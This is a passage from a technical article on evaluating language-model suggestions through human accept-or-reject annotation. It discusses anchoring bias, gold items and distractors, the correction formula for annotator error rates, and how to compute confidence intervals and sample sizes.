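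The correction formula can allow for anchoring if planted items appear on screen the same way as the model's suggestions. Error rates from unaided work don't reflect anchoring, so they would give the wrong correction. The online workers agreed with GPT-4 about 84% of the time when they could see its verdict. Correcting that figure with their unaided error rates would give GPT-4 an accuracy of 128% instead of 80%.

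### When corrected output becomes the answer key

Many projects have a program label their data first, a practice called pre-annotation, and ask annotators to fix its mistakes. The projects may then use the corrected labels as an answer key for testing programs, including the one that made the original labels. If the annotators replace every label they reject, that program's score is the share of its labels that they accepted. Suppose a program is right 60% of the time, and annotators accept all its right labels and a quarter of its wrong ones. It will score 70%, which will look like ordinary accuracy against human answers.

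In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this inflation in an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers marked the themes in 200 excerpts from New York conversations about Covid-19. A theme went into the answer key if at least three of five workers chose it. The researchers scored models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones.

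GPT-4 scored 0.47 against an answer key from unaided workers and 0.79 against one from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The number of excerpts assigned to one theme, "basing decisions on data", rose from 4 to 19 after workers had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Workers who saw suggestions passed simple checks of understanding about as often as unaided workers, so attention checks would not have revealed the problem.

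The lower score may underestimate the model's accuracy. Unaided workers may overlook a theme or choose only one of several reasonable ones, and comparing the model's answers with theirs then penalises it much as exact matching does. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what sentences reveal about their speakers, a language model found some examples that annotators had missed. To find out which answer key is better, someone has to judge the disagreements without knowing where each answer came from.

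### The test on syntactic annotation

*Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) included such a test. Syntactic annotators mark each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. In "she reads books", "books" depends on "reads" as its object. A parser is a program that makes these annotations automatically.

Five MIT students with two months of training and five months of practice worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each sentence, one student annotated from scratch and a second corrected the result. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, and a fourth corrected that of the RBG parser. The students did not know whether they were correcting a person's work or a program's. The table shows the share of words for which each parser's dependency and relation matched each of the three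 corrected versions.

| Answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotation | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers score almost the same on the human-based key, but each leads by about 4 points on the key made from its own output. Each also scores 2 to 3 points higher on the key made from the other's output than on the human-based key, presumably because they make some of the same mistakes. Pre-annotating with a different program therefore reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it.

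A parser's score on its own key is its acceptance rate, the share of its analyses that the students approved. Turbo's was 89.2%, so the students rejected 10.8% of its analyses. If the human-based key were entirely right, 17.7% of Turbo's analyses would be wrong, and the students would have approved at least 39% of those mistakes. For RBG, the figure would be at least 32%.

Wherever the keys differed, the student who had not worked on the sentence then ranked the competing answers, which appeared in random order without their sources. These judges preferred the human-based answer in 57 to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. Correcting parser output had therefore produced a worse key as well as higher scores. But the judges preferred the parser-based answer in the other cases, so the human-based key also contained mistakes, and the shares of parser mistakes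 that the students approved may be lower than 39% and 32%.

Most of the harm came from mistakes that only one parser made. The judges preferred the human-based answer 74 to 85% of the time when a student had approved an answer that only one parser gave, but only 52 to 58% of the time when both parsers gave the approved answer.

The comparison of quality was uneven because two people worked on each human-based analysis and only one on each parser-based analysis. Berzak and colleagues added the second person to remove errors. They note that corrected output was better than annotation from scratch in an earlier experiment without this step, done for the Penn Treebank, a collection of analysed sentences. The extra person may explain some of the difference in quality, but not why each parser does best on its own key.

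### Studies that found little or no harm

In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) considered the bias in their study negligible. Nine experts in medicine or teaching read students' explanations of a diagnosis and marked steps such as proposing a hypothesis or weighing evidence. Five saw a model's suggestions, and four never did.

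Experts who saw the model's suggestions agreed with the model more than unaided experts did, by about 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they agreed with the unaided experts about as well as the unaided experts agreed with one another, and they accepted only 54 to 56% of the suggestions.

A difference of 0.1 matters for measuring the model, though it may not matter much for building a training set. While the main model was giving suggestions, the unaided experts' agreement with it was only 0.40 to 0.56. Agreement was 14 to 35% higher among the experts who saw suggestions.

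In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021), suggestions seemed to help untrained students sort tweets about pandemic measures into four categories. Judged against experts' labels, the students were 71% accurate without suggestions and 91% with them. However, the researchers had trained the suggestion model on the same tweets they used for this test, so 97% of its suggestions were right, compared with 68% on tweets it had not seen. A student who accepted every suggestion in the test would have scored 97%, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of wrong suggestions. The students did reject more than a quarter of all suggestions in both rounds of the study.

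Better evidence comes from *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), in which four annotators analysed Czech sentences, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by correcting a parser's output. They linked 96.5% of words correctly either way, but working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. The answer key was fairly independent of the parser. For each text, two annotators worked from scratch, two corrected the parser's output, and the people who set the guidelines resolved the disagreements. A parser mistake could escape their notice only if both annotators working from scratch made it too.

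The quality of the suggestions may explain part of the split. The Czech parser got 91% of words right on similar texts, though somewhat fewer in the experiment itself. The parsers that Berzak and colleagues tested got 82% right. If annotators miss a third of a parser's mistakes, about 3% of words remain wrong at 91% accuracy and 6% at 82%.

Experience may also affect how readily people accept a model's suggestions. The experts in medicine and teaching had already annotated many similar texts, and they had instructions to accept only labels they would have chosen anyway. But the MIT students were also experienced and still approved many mistakes. In the experiment by Chen, Li and colleagues, trained tutors followed fewer wrong verdicts than online workers, but also fewer right ones.

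The studies also measured different outcomes. Mikulová and colleagues compared the quality of the annotations, not the parser's scores against different answer keys. Annotations that start from a parser's output can be as good overall as those made without it and still contain more of the parser's own mistakes.

### The effort of rejecting a suggestion

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each worker marked ten figures as correct or incorrect. The figures were labelled as coming from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them to control the errors. Half of the workers also had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

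These workers reported fewer errors, accepting more of the wrong figures and more of the right ones, so both *f* and *s* rose. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, although an analysis that adjusted for workers' characteristics found no difference. Four of the seven figures used to calculate accuracy were wrong, so accuracy would have fallen if *s* had not risen more than *f*. The extra work therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept figures, but no worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

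Annotators who are unsure tend to choose the easier button. Suppose annotators accept 75% of right suggestions (*s* = 0.75) and 10% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.10), and that they are unsure about 20% of each kind and accept half of those. If rejecting becomes more work and they accept 80% of the unsure cases instead, *s* rises to 0.81 and *f* to 0.16. The acceptance rate of a model that is right 60% of the time then rises from 49% to 55%. Correcting the 55% with the old values of *s* and *f* gives an accuracy of 69%, while using values measured on planted items with the new buttons gives the true 60%.

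METR's maintainers had a similar incentive to accept, since they had to give a reason when they requested changes. They accepted 68% of merged patches, and that figure already includes any such effect on *s*, but the incentive may also have raised *f*, which was not measured.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues also made the first three figures all correct for half of the workers and all wrong for the rest. This had no meaningful effect on the next seven decisions. The workers may have judged each figure separately, or they may have already held beliefs about AI that three examples could not change. Ten tables may also be too few for trust to grow or fade. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of workers made no clear difference either.

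Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered an earlier survey, those who viewed AI favourably accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did and were less accurate, although sceptics rejected more correct figures. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so some other trait may explain the difference. Even so, a team of AI enthusiasts judging its own model may have a higher *f* than other annotators.

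Every worker in this experiment saw a suggested figure, so it cannot show how much anchoring there was in total.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct way to measure anchoring is to have a random group of annotators answer the same questions without suggestions. Comparing their agreement with the model to that of the other annotators shows how much seeing the suggestions raises agreement. This requires extra annotation, which is often slower than checking. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels and then labelled texts without seeing its answers. Agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to checking. With two annotators and only 40 texts in the first phase, this is weak evidence that anchoring was harmless. In Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, however, workers were faster without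 suggestions, taking 54 seconds per excerpt compared with 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions they saw.

Annotators can also answer before they see the suggestion, as they did in *WhoSaidIt*. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for signs of disease in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own findings first agreed with an AI tool less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. They found the tool less useful and rarely changed their minds after seeing its findings, so they may have anchored on their own first answers. In accept-or-reject studies, this remedy probably works best for questions with one right answer, because an annotator who has already filled a gap in a text may be less willing to accept a good alternative.

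Another remedy is to make accepting a suggestion take as much effort as rejecting it. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) had 129 students decide on eight AI suggestions for improving their own research proposals. Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. About half of the students had to write a short reason each time they accepted or rejected a suggestion. They accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, a discrimination gap of 0.45. The other students accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones, a gap of 0.16.

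Among students who did not simply accept every suggestion, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two without. Many of the reasons were perfunctory, such as "worth adding". No group had to give reasons only for rejections, so the benefit may come from writing reasons at all and not from making accepting and rejecting equally effortful. Beck, Eckman and colleagues suggest a less demanding way to equalise effort, in which one group judges the suggestions and another corrects the rejected ones, but they did not test it.

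*To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that other interface designs that force people to think also reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice, compared with simply explaining the advice. However, people liked these designs less.

Hiding the sources of suggestions and shuffling their order prevents annotators from favouring a known source or a fixed position, and takes almost no extra work. These steps do not stop a displayed answer from influencing annotators' judgement. The MIT students did not know whose work they were correcting and still approved many of the parsers' mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, telling workers that suggestions came from an AI made little difference. With or without that notice, at least 81% of GPT-4's suggestions ended up in the answer key, compared with 40% when workers had not seen them.

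Annotators who see conflicting answers have no single answer to start from. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labelling historical documents, uses agreement between independent models as a sign of quality and shows human judges two conflicting outputs. Berzak and colleagues propose that annotators review the answers on which several parsers agree and annotate the rest from scratch. This would keep much of the time saved by pre-annotation, but annotators could still approve mistakes that the parsers share.

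## Whether planted items resemble the model's own right and wrong answers

The correction formula gives the true accuracy only if annotators accept the model's right suggestions as often as they accept gold items, and its wrong suggestions as often as they accept distractors. This condition is called the transfer assumption because researchers apply error rates from the planted items to the model's suggestions.

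Lee and colleagues show that the proportion of right suggestions can differ between the two sets without biasing the estimate. Their result assumes that the judge treats right answers the same way in both sets, and does the same for wrong answers.

That assumption failed in the earlier reversed comparison. Fiedler used one language model to judge two others on the same biology questions, and the judge's discrimination gap was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the better model 33 points behind when it was actually 5 points ahead. On mathematics questions the gaps were 0.52 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into a 9-point deficit.

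Epidemiologists call a similar problem spectrum bias. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* compared antibody tests on a whole population sample and on only those people whose antibody levels were clearly high or clearly absent. One test's sensitivity was nearly 10 points higher on the clear cases. *Serology Assays Used in SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence Surveys Worldwide* therefore warns that *s* and *f* are not fixed properties of a test.

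### When distractors are too easy

Suppose that annotators accept 60% of a model's suggestions, 75% of gold items and 10% of random phrases. The corrected accuracy is 77%, so the annotators seem to have underestimated the model. But if they accept 40% of the model's own mistakes, which read better than random phrases, the true accuracy is

(0.60 − 0.40)/(0.75 − 0.40) ≈ 57%

and they have overestimated it. By the condition given earlier for the direction of the bias, the verdict changes at

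*f* = (1 − *s*)*a*/(1 − *a*)

which is 0.375 here. Mistakes in *f* also matter more as *f* rises. Near 0.10, one extra point of *f* lowers the corrected accuracy by about a third of a point. Near 0.40, it lowers it by 1.2 points.

### When gold items are too hard or too easy

When a model is usually right, it matters more that gold items resemble its right answers than that distractors resemble its wrong ones, because the leftover-error formula given earlier multiplies a mismatch in *s* by θ and a mismatch in *f* by 1 − θ. If the model is right 77% of the time, a 5-point mismatch in *s* causes more than three times as much error as a 5-point mismatch in *f*.

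Annotators can accept the original wording less often than the model's right answers, because language models tend to suggest common phrases and the original author may have used a rare one. If annotators accept 75% of originals but 85% of the model's right answers, the formula still gives 77% in the example above, but the true accuracy is 67%.

Gap length can have the same effect, even if annotators treat originals and right suggestions alike within each gap. Suppose half the gaps are short and half are long. Annotators accept 90% of originals in short gaps and 60% in long ones, which averages 75%. The model is right 80% of the time in short gaps and 40% in long ones, so two thirds of its right suggestions are in short gaps, and annotators accept 80% of its right suggestions overall. With *f* = 0.10, a single correction across all gaps gives an accuracy of 65% instead of the true 60%. Correcting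 each gap length separately and averaging the results gives 60%.

Gold items taken from an answer key can also be wrong. When Palta and colleagues showed people all the options for each question, the majority disagreed with the official answer on up to 13% of questions. Annotators who reject a faulty official answer make the estimate of *s* too low, which again makes the corrected accuracy too high.

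Annotators can also accept gold items too readily, for example when a specialist remembers the inscription. The corrected accuracy is then too low, as in the earlier example where annotators judged the model's suggestions more harshly than the originals.

Gold items can be too easy even if nobody recognises them. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) studied programs that detect fallacies (common errors of reasoning) in online comments. One program wrongly flagged 16.6% of the ordinary valid comments in a standard collection. It wrongly flagged 58.9% of valid arguments that a language model had written to follow the same pattern as a fallacy, such as an appeal to a genuine expert. If an unflagged argument counts as accepted, *s* fell from 0.83 to 0.41.

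The size of that drop depends on how the language model wrote the arguments, and it was measured with a program, not a person, as the judge. People confirmed that 67 of a sample of 72 such arguments were valid, so mislabelled items don't explain the drop. The model's own output is a safer source of gold items, if specialists can confirm which suggestions are right.

### Five ways to make distractors

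| Distractor | Main cost | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | Almost none | Annotators reject it too easily, so *f* is too low |
| Text from a similar context | A search and a check that the text doesn't fit | It may still be easier to reject than the model's mistakes, or it may be acceptable |
| Edited correct answer | Writing and checking each edit | Researchers choose the kinds of error, so *f* can be too low or too high |
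| Wrong answer scored for plausibility | Many calls to a language model | The scores may not match what convinces annotators, and some answers may be right |
| The model's own confirmed mistake | Tests or slow expert review | Mistakes that the check misses are left out, so *f* is probably too low |

Judges can often reject random text, as used in the Akkadian study, on grammar alone. A phrase of the same length and grammatical form from another text of the same genre is harder to reject, but it is also more likely to fit, especially in texts that repeat set formulas.

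Multiple-choice tests provide ready-made wrong answers, but these vary widely in difficulty. In the ratings by Palta and colleagues, the lowest-rated option averaged 2.12 out of 5 on Social IQa and 1.43 on CommonsenseQA, while many of the second-highest-rated options were plausible enough to accept.

If a share *c* of the distractors is actually acceptable, and annotators accept those as often as other right suggestions, the measured rate is

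*f* measured = (1 − *c*)*f* + *cs*

If *s* is 0.75, the true *f* is 0.10 and one distractor in five is acceptable, the measured rate is 0.23, which lowers the corrected accuracy from 77% to 71%. A specialist can check a sample of distractors to estimate *c*, and researchers can then solve the equation for *f*. Distractors that are too easy bias the result in the opposite direction, so the two faults may partly cancel.

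Editing a correct answer can produce a fluent mistake. Changing "of the former" to "of the latter" reverses the meaning, but changing it to "of the previous" leaves an acceptable phrase. Automatic methods don't always produce convincing mistakes. *SODAPOP* (2022) describes distractors that a program generated from correct answers about social situations. Of 1,000 sampled distractors, 64 contained only punctuation, and the rest averaged 1.81 out of 5 for plausibility.

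In *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful*, Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) had a language model write ten wrong answers to each of 10,000 factual questions and score each one's plausibility. The model then compared the answers in pairs to refine the scores. To check these comparisons, the researchers asked six people, in two groups of three, which answer in each of 500 pairs was more plausible. The model's choice matched the majority's 79% of the time overall but only 69% of the time on hard questions, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

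Higher-scoring wrong answers were harder for language models to reject, so the scores are useful for choosing distractors of different difficulty, but they do not show how often people would accept those answers. The instructions excluded only the stored answer, so the supposedly wrong answers could have included another correct one, such as "Jicheng" in the Beijing question.

### Using the model's real mistakes

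A random sample of a model's own suggestions reflects its mistakes more closely than planted items can. Researchers can have tests or specialists establish which suggestions in the sample are right. This gives *s* and *f* for the model's own suggestions, along with a direct estimate of its accuracy. The cheaper plausibility judgements then only make that estimate more precise.

The check can miss mistakes too, because tests detect only some faults and a specialist may overlook the same subtle mistakes as the annotators. When this happens, the confirmed mistakes are easier to spot than the rest, and *f* is too low.

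Deliberately choosing difficult cases gives different results from sampling at random. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, examined an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims in chatbot replies. For one type of prompt, 67% of its flags were right in a sample chosen to contain many hard cases, compared with 96% in a balanced sample. Here, "right" means that the flag agreed with another language model's label. Crayton also notes that checking more replies reduces the uncertainty but doesn't establish that the results apply to a different set of replies.

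Researchers need only a few of a model's real mistakes to test whether artificial ones resemble them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes a program that inserts errors into step-by-step reasoning. The researchers cut off each of a model's faulty solutions just before the first wrong step and had the program generate 10,000 wrong next steps. These included the model's actual mistake in 95 to 99% of cases, depending on the model.

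This shows that the program can produce nearly all of the models' mistakes, but not that it produces them in the right proportions. A mistake the models often make could appear only once in 10,000 artificial ones. An annotation study can compare the two more directly by planting confirmed model mistakes beside artificial ones and checking whether annotators accept both equally often.

### What eight planted fallacies show

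The fallacy study also tested three student volunteers, who assessed the 72 sampled arguments with eight known fallacies mixed in. They caught seven, seven and six of the fallacies, so together they missed 4 out of 24. If missing a fallacy counts as accepting a wrong suggestion, *f* is 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.07 to 0.36.

That interval treats the 24 decisions as independent, but all three volunteers saw the same eight fallacies. If the decisions were only as informative as eight independent ones, the interval would be about 0.04 to 0.51. With *a* = 0.60 and *s* = 0.75, the estimated accuracy is between 62% and 78% using the narrower interval, and between 37% and 79% using the wider one.

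Two other groups in the study did related tasks. One missed 2 fallacies in 18 decisions, and the other missed 3 in 12. With all the groups combined, *f* is again 0.17, with an interval of about 0.09 to 0.29 if the decisions are independent. Combining the groups is questionable because their tasks differed.

These rates may be lower than in ordinary annotation, because the three volunteers saw which pattern of reasoning each argument was supposed to use and which question would expose a misuse of it. An annotator who doesn't know what kind of mistake to look for would probably miss more.

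They could also be too high if some of the planted fallacies were valid. Singh and colleagues took the fallacies from existing collections. When the makers of one collection asked people to write fallacious comments, experts judged 12 of 237 to be "fallacy-like but valid".

Uncertainty about *f* matters little for the study's own conclusion. The volunteers approved 67 of the 72 arguments by majority vote, or 93%. Their four misses could have produced majority approval for at most two of the eight fallacies, so the vote's *f* on these items was at most 0.25. Even at that value, the corrected share is about 91% if the volunteers never rejected a valid argument.

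### How the kind of mistake changes *f*

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and measured how many of them each of 12 AI reviewing systems found. The results therefore don't give error rates for people. The table shows the share of errors missed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions and by Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which retrieves and reads the cited papers.

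| Kind of error | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, astrophysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented source | 82% | 42% | 53% |
| Numerical | 20% | 9% | 20% |
| Mathematical | 24% | 9% | 26% |
| General, such as a contradiction | 27% | 16% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from about 45 errors, so small differences mean little. But the overall miss rate clearly depends on the mix of errors. The researchers planted the four kinds of astrophysics error in nearly equal numbers, and GPT-5.5 missed 39% of them overall. If 80% of the errors had misrepresented a source, it would have missed about 70%.

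Most systems found more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, but the three strongest still found 57 to 73% of the subtle errors, such as a changed sign on a minor term in an equation.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and again used AI reviewers. The first errors were so easy that the models caught nearly all of them. Litvak then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information. In the final set, the best system missed 29 errors and the worst missed 70. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions.

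The first set would have given an *f* close to zero, and the final set an *f* of at least 0.29. Neither is necessarily the rate for natural errors. Zubeldia and colleagues acknowledge that their planted errors may not match the real ones, as does Litvak. Using random text can make *f* too low, and revising distractors until reviewers miss enough of them can make it too high.

Human reviewers' success also depends on the kind of error. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three papers with planted errors to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On the first paper, reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors, missing 71%. They detected biased randomisation (a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments) more often than any other error. These reviewers had to search a whole paper for problems, which is harder than judging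 one marked suggestion, so 0.71 would be a poor estimate of *f* for most annotation studies.

Researchers who know which kinds of mistake a model makes can estimate *f* separately for each kind and weight the estimates by how common each kind is. *Seroprevalence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 IgG in Juba* reports a similar adjustment for *s* in an antibody survey. The survey team resampled known infections so that 80% were mild, the share they expected in the city's young population, and estimated a sensitivity of 65.5%. Litvak proposes weighting planted errors by their frequency in real papers, but finding that frequency requires expert review of a random sample.

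### Reporting accuracy over a range of *f*

When researchers can't show that their distractors match the model's mistakes, they can report the corrected accuracy for several values of *f*. The table does this for an acceptance rate of 60% and varies *s* as well, because gold items may also be unrepresentative.

| *f* | Accuracy if *s* = 0.70 | Accuracy if *s* = 0.75 | Accuracy if *s* = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
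| 0 | 86% | 80% | 71% |
| 0.10 | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 73% | 62% |
| 0.30 | 75% | 67% | 55% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 40% | 29% |

The table needs no values of *f* above 0.60, since *f* cannot exceed the acceptance rate.

Planted items can narrow the range further. Researchers could use random text as easy distractors, and carefully edited answers or confirmed mistakes as difficult ones. This works if the model's typical mistake is harder to reject than random text but no harder than the difficult distractors. If annotators accept 10% of the easy distractors and 40% of the difficult ones, and *s* is 0.75, the accuracy is between 57% and 77%.

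The value of *f* at which the verdict changes should appear beside the range. It is 0.45 when *s* is 0.70, 0.375 when *s* is 0.75 and 0.225 when *s* is 0.85. With *s* = 0.75 and a range of 0.10 to 0.40, the results cannot show whether the annotators underestimated or overestimated the model. If the annotators had accepted only 30% of the difficult distractors, the results would show that they underestimated the model and that its true accuracy was between 67% and 77%.

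## How uncertain the corrected figure is, and how many planted items it needs

Even planted items that closely resemble the model's suggestions are only a sample. Annotators who would accept 75% of all originals might accept 70% or 80% of the 70 originals in the sample. This chance variation carries over into the corrected accuracy, and the correction formula enlarges it by dividing by the discrimination gap.

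### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose an evaluator judges 210 of a model's suggestions, plus 70 gold items and 70 distractors, as each Assyriologist did in the Akkadian study. With the invented rates used earlier, *a* = 0.60, *s* = 0.75 and *f* = 0.10, the corrected accuracy is 77%.

A one-point error in *a* shifts this figure by 1/(*s* − *f*), or 1.5 points. A one-point error in *s* shifts it by θ/(*s* − *f*), or 1.2 points, and a one-point error in *f* shifts it by (1 − θ)/(*s* − *f*), or 0.36 points.

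A rate *r* measured on *n* independent items has a variance of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n*. Multiplying each rate's variance by the square of its effect and adding the results gives the approximate variance of the corrected accuracy:

Var(θ) ≈ [ *a*(1 − *a*)/*M* + θ²*s*(1 − *s*)/*G* + (1 − θ)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*D* ] / (*s* − *f*)²

Here *M* is the number of judgements of the model's suggestions, *G* the number of gold items and *D* the number of distractors. Choi and colleagues give this formula for automated judges and a matching one for human judges.

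| Source | Judgements | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's suggestions | 210 | 0.00114 | 41% |
| Gold items | 70 | 0.00158 | 57% |
| Distractors | 70 | 0.00007 | 2% |

The terms add up to 0.0028. Dividing by 0.65² and taking the square root gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.081, compared with only 0.034 for the raw acceptance rate. The 95% interval for the corrected accuracy extends about two standard errors either way, from 61% to 93%.

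Judging more of the model's suggestions shrinks only the first term. With 2,100 suggestions instead of 210, the standard error would still be 0.065, and no number of suggestions could bring it below 0.063. Researchers can get below that only by planting more items or by finding annotators who are better at telling correct items from incorrect ones.

A smaller gap makes the corrected figure less certain. If annotators accepted 40% of distractors instead of 10%, the same 350 judgements would give a corrected accuracy of 57% with a standard error of 14.7 points, which means a margin of error of about 29 points either way.

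Correction is clearly worthwhile in the main example, because the raw rate is 17 points below the corrected figure. It doesn't reduce the typical error with very good annotators, such as the earlier ones with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.02, who underrate a 60% model by about 2 points. Correction removes that bias but adds chance error, so the typical error from both sources combined is 4.1 points with or without it. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner showing that correction can even increase the typical error.

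### Dividing the planted items between gold and distractors

In the example, researchers would do better to plant more gold items and fewer distractors. Write *A* for θ²*s*(1 − *s*) and *B* for (1 − θ)²*f*(1 − *f*), so that the planted items contribute *A*/*G* + *B*/*D*. One more gold item lowers this sum by about *A*/*G*², and one fewer distractor raises it by about *B*/*D*². Swapping a distractor for a gold item therefore helps until the two amounts are equal, which happens when

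*G* : *D* = θ√(*s*(1 − *s*)) : (1 − θ)√(*f*(1 − *f*))

With the rates above, the best ratio of gold items to distractors is 4.8 to 1, or 116 gold items and 24 distractors out of 140. This ratio depends heavily on the model's accuracy. For a model that is right only 20% of the time, the same annotators would need almost three distractors for every gold item.

Researchers don't know θ, *s* or *f* when they plan a study. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, for example ten items of each kind, and then using an approximate ratio:

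*G* : *D* = 1 : (1/*a* − 1)√(*f*/(1 − *s*))

They derived it for judges who make few errors of either kind. In the example, it gives 98 gold items and 42 distractors. The table compares the three ways of dividing the 140 planted items, and its last column shows what happens if the distractors are much more convincing than the researchers expected.

| Gold items, distractors | Standard error if *f* = 0.10 | Standard error if *f* = 0.40 |
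|---|---|---|
| 70, 70 | 0.081 | 0.147 |
| 98, 42 | 0.075 | 0.152 |
| 116, 24 | 0.074 | 0.169 |

The approximate ratio gets most of the benefit of the best one and loses much less if *f* turns out higher than planned, which matters because a ten-item pilot measures *f* poorly. Even the equal split does reasonably well, so an imperfect split is a much smaller problem than too few planted items.

### How many items a five-point margin needs

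A 95% interval of plus or minus five percentage points requires a standard error of about 0.0255, less than a third of the one in the example. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of items, a study with the same proportions would need about ten times as many items. The table compares this design with two more efficient ones for the same rates.

| Design | Model's suggestions | Gold items | Distractors |
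|---|---|---|---|
| Same proportions as before | 2,136 | 712 | 712 |
| Fewest judgements in total | 1,590 | 1,081 | 225 |
| Fewest planted items | No limit | 488 | 102 |

The design that needs the fewest judgements takes about 2,900, compared with 3,560 for the original proportions. It also needs more than a thousand gaps, because each gap has only one original. A ten-point margin takes a quarter as many judgements, about 725, which is more realistic for a study that depends on a few specialists.

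These numbers hold only if the annotators perform as expected. If the true *f* is 0.40, the design with 2,896 judgements gives a margin of about ten points instead of five. A pilot should therefore use distractors as convincing as those in the main study.

### Intervals for small samples

The variance formula works well for large samples but less well for small ones. It treats the corrected accuracy as linear in each rate, although dividing by *s* − *f* makes the relationship curved. It also gives zero uncertainty for *f* if annotators reject every distractor, but even if they reject all 70 of 70, the true *f* could still be about 5%. Using 5% instead of zero lowers the corrected accuracy only from 80% to 79% when *a* is 0.60, but from 23% to 17% when *a* is 0.17, as it is for the longest gaps in the Akkadian study.

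Some published intervals leave out the uncertainty in *s* and *f*. Of the older methods that Flor and colleagues compared, only Rogan and Gladen's interval includes it, and that interval performs poorly because it assumes a normal distribution.

In 2014, Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published a better interval for surveys of disease, which Lee and colleagues apply to language models. For a 95% interval, the steps are:

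1. Add one acceptance and one rejection to the gold items, and the same to the distractors.
2. Add 1.92 acceptances and 1.92 rejections to the judgements of the model's suggestions.
3. Recalculate the corrected accuracy and its standard error from these adjusted counts.
4. Move the centre of the interval by 7.68 × [θ*s*(1 − *s*)/*G* − (1 − θ)*f*(1 − *f*)/*D*], again with the adjusted values.
5. Go 1.96 standard errors either way and cut off anything below 0 or above 100%.

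In the example, this gives an interval of 62% to 95% instead of 61% to 93%. The change is small because 70 planted items of each kind is a fair number. Lee and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 model answers and 200 items for measuring the judge's errors. The intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, whatever it was. Ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it, except when it was close to the value at which the two kinds of error cancel.

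The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by drawing a new sample of the same size from the judgements, with replacement, so some judgements can appear more than once and others not at all. Each new sample is used to recalculate *a*, *s*, *f* and the corrected accuracy. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This needs no formula for the variance, but the interval can miss the true rate more than 5% of the time when that rate is close to 0. In simulations of a disease survey with 371 people, *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) found that 95% bootstrap intervals could contain the true rate only about 90% of the time when 5% of people had the disease. The same problem arises with a model that is almost always wrong. If annotators accept no distractors, every repetition also has *f* = 0, so the interval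 leaves out the uncertainty in *f*.

A Bayesian calculation avoids this. The program repeatedly draws plausible values of the three rates and computes the corrected accuracy each time. Crayton used 200,000 draws and the Jeffreys prior, a standard starting assumption that in effect adds half an acceptance and half a rejection to each set of items. The estimated error rate therefore remained uncertain even when a scorer had made no errors of that kind in a small sample. In Flor and colleagues' simulations, the Bayesian intervals and Lang and Reiczigel's both performed well, with the Bayesian ones slightly shorter. Either is a sound choice for a study with a few dozen planted items.

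### Why to resample whole gaps

All these calculations treat the judgements as independent, but annotators often judge several options for one gap together. If the surrounding text is hard to understand, they may reject all three of the model's suggestions and the original. The 210 judgements then contain less information than 210 judgements of separate gaps.

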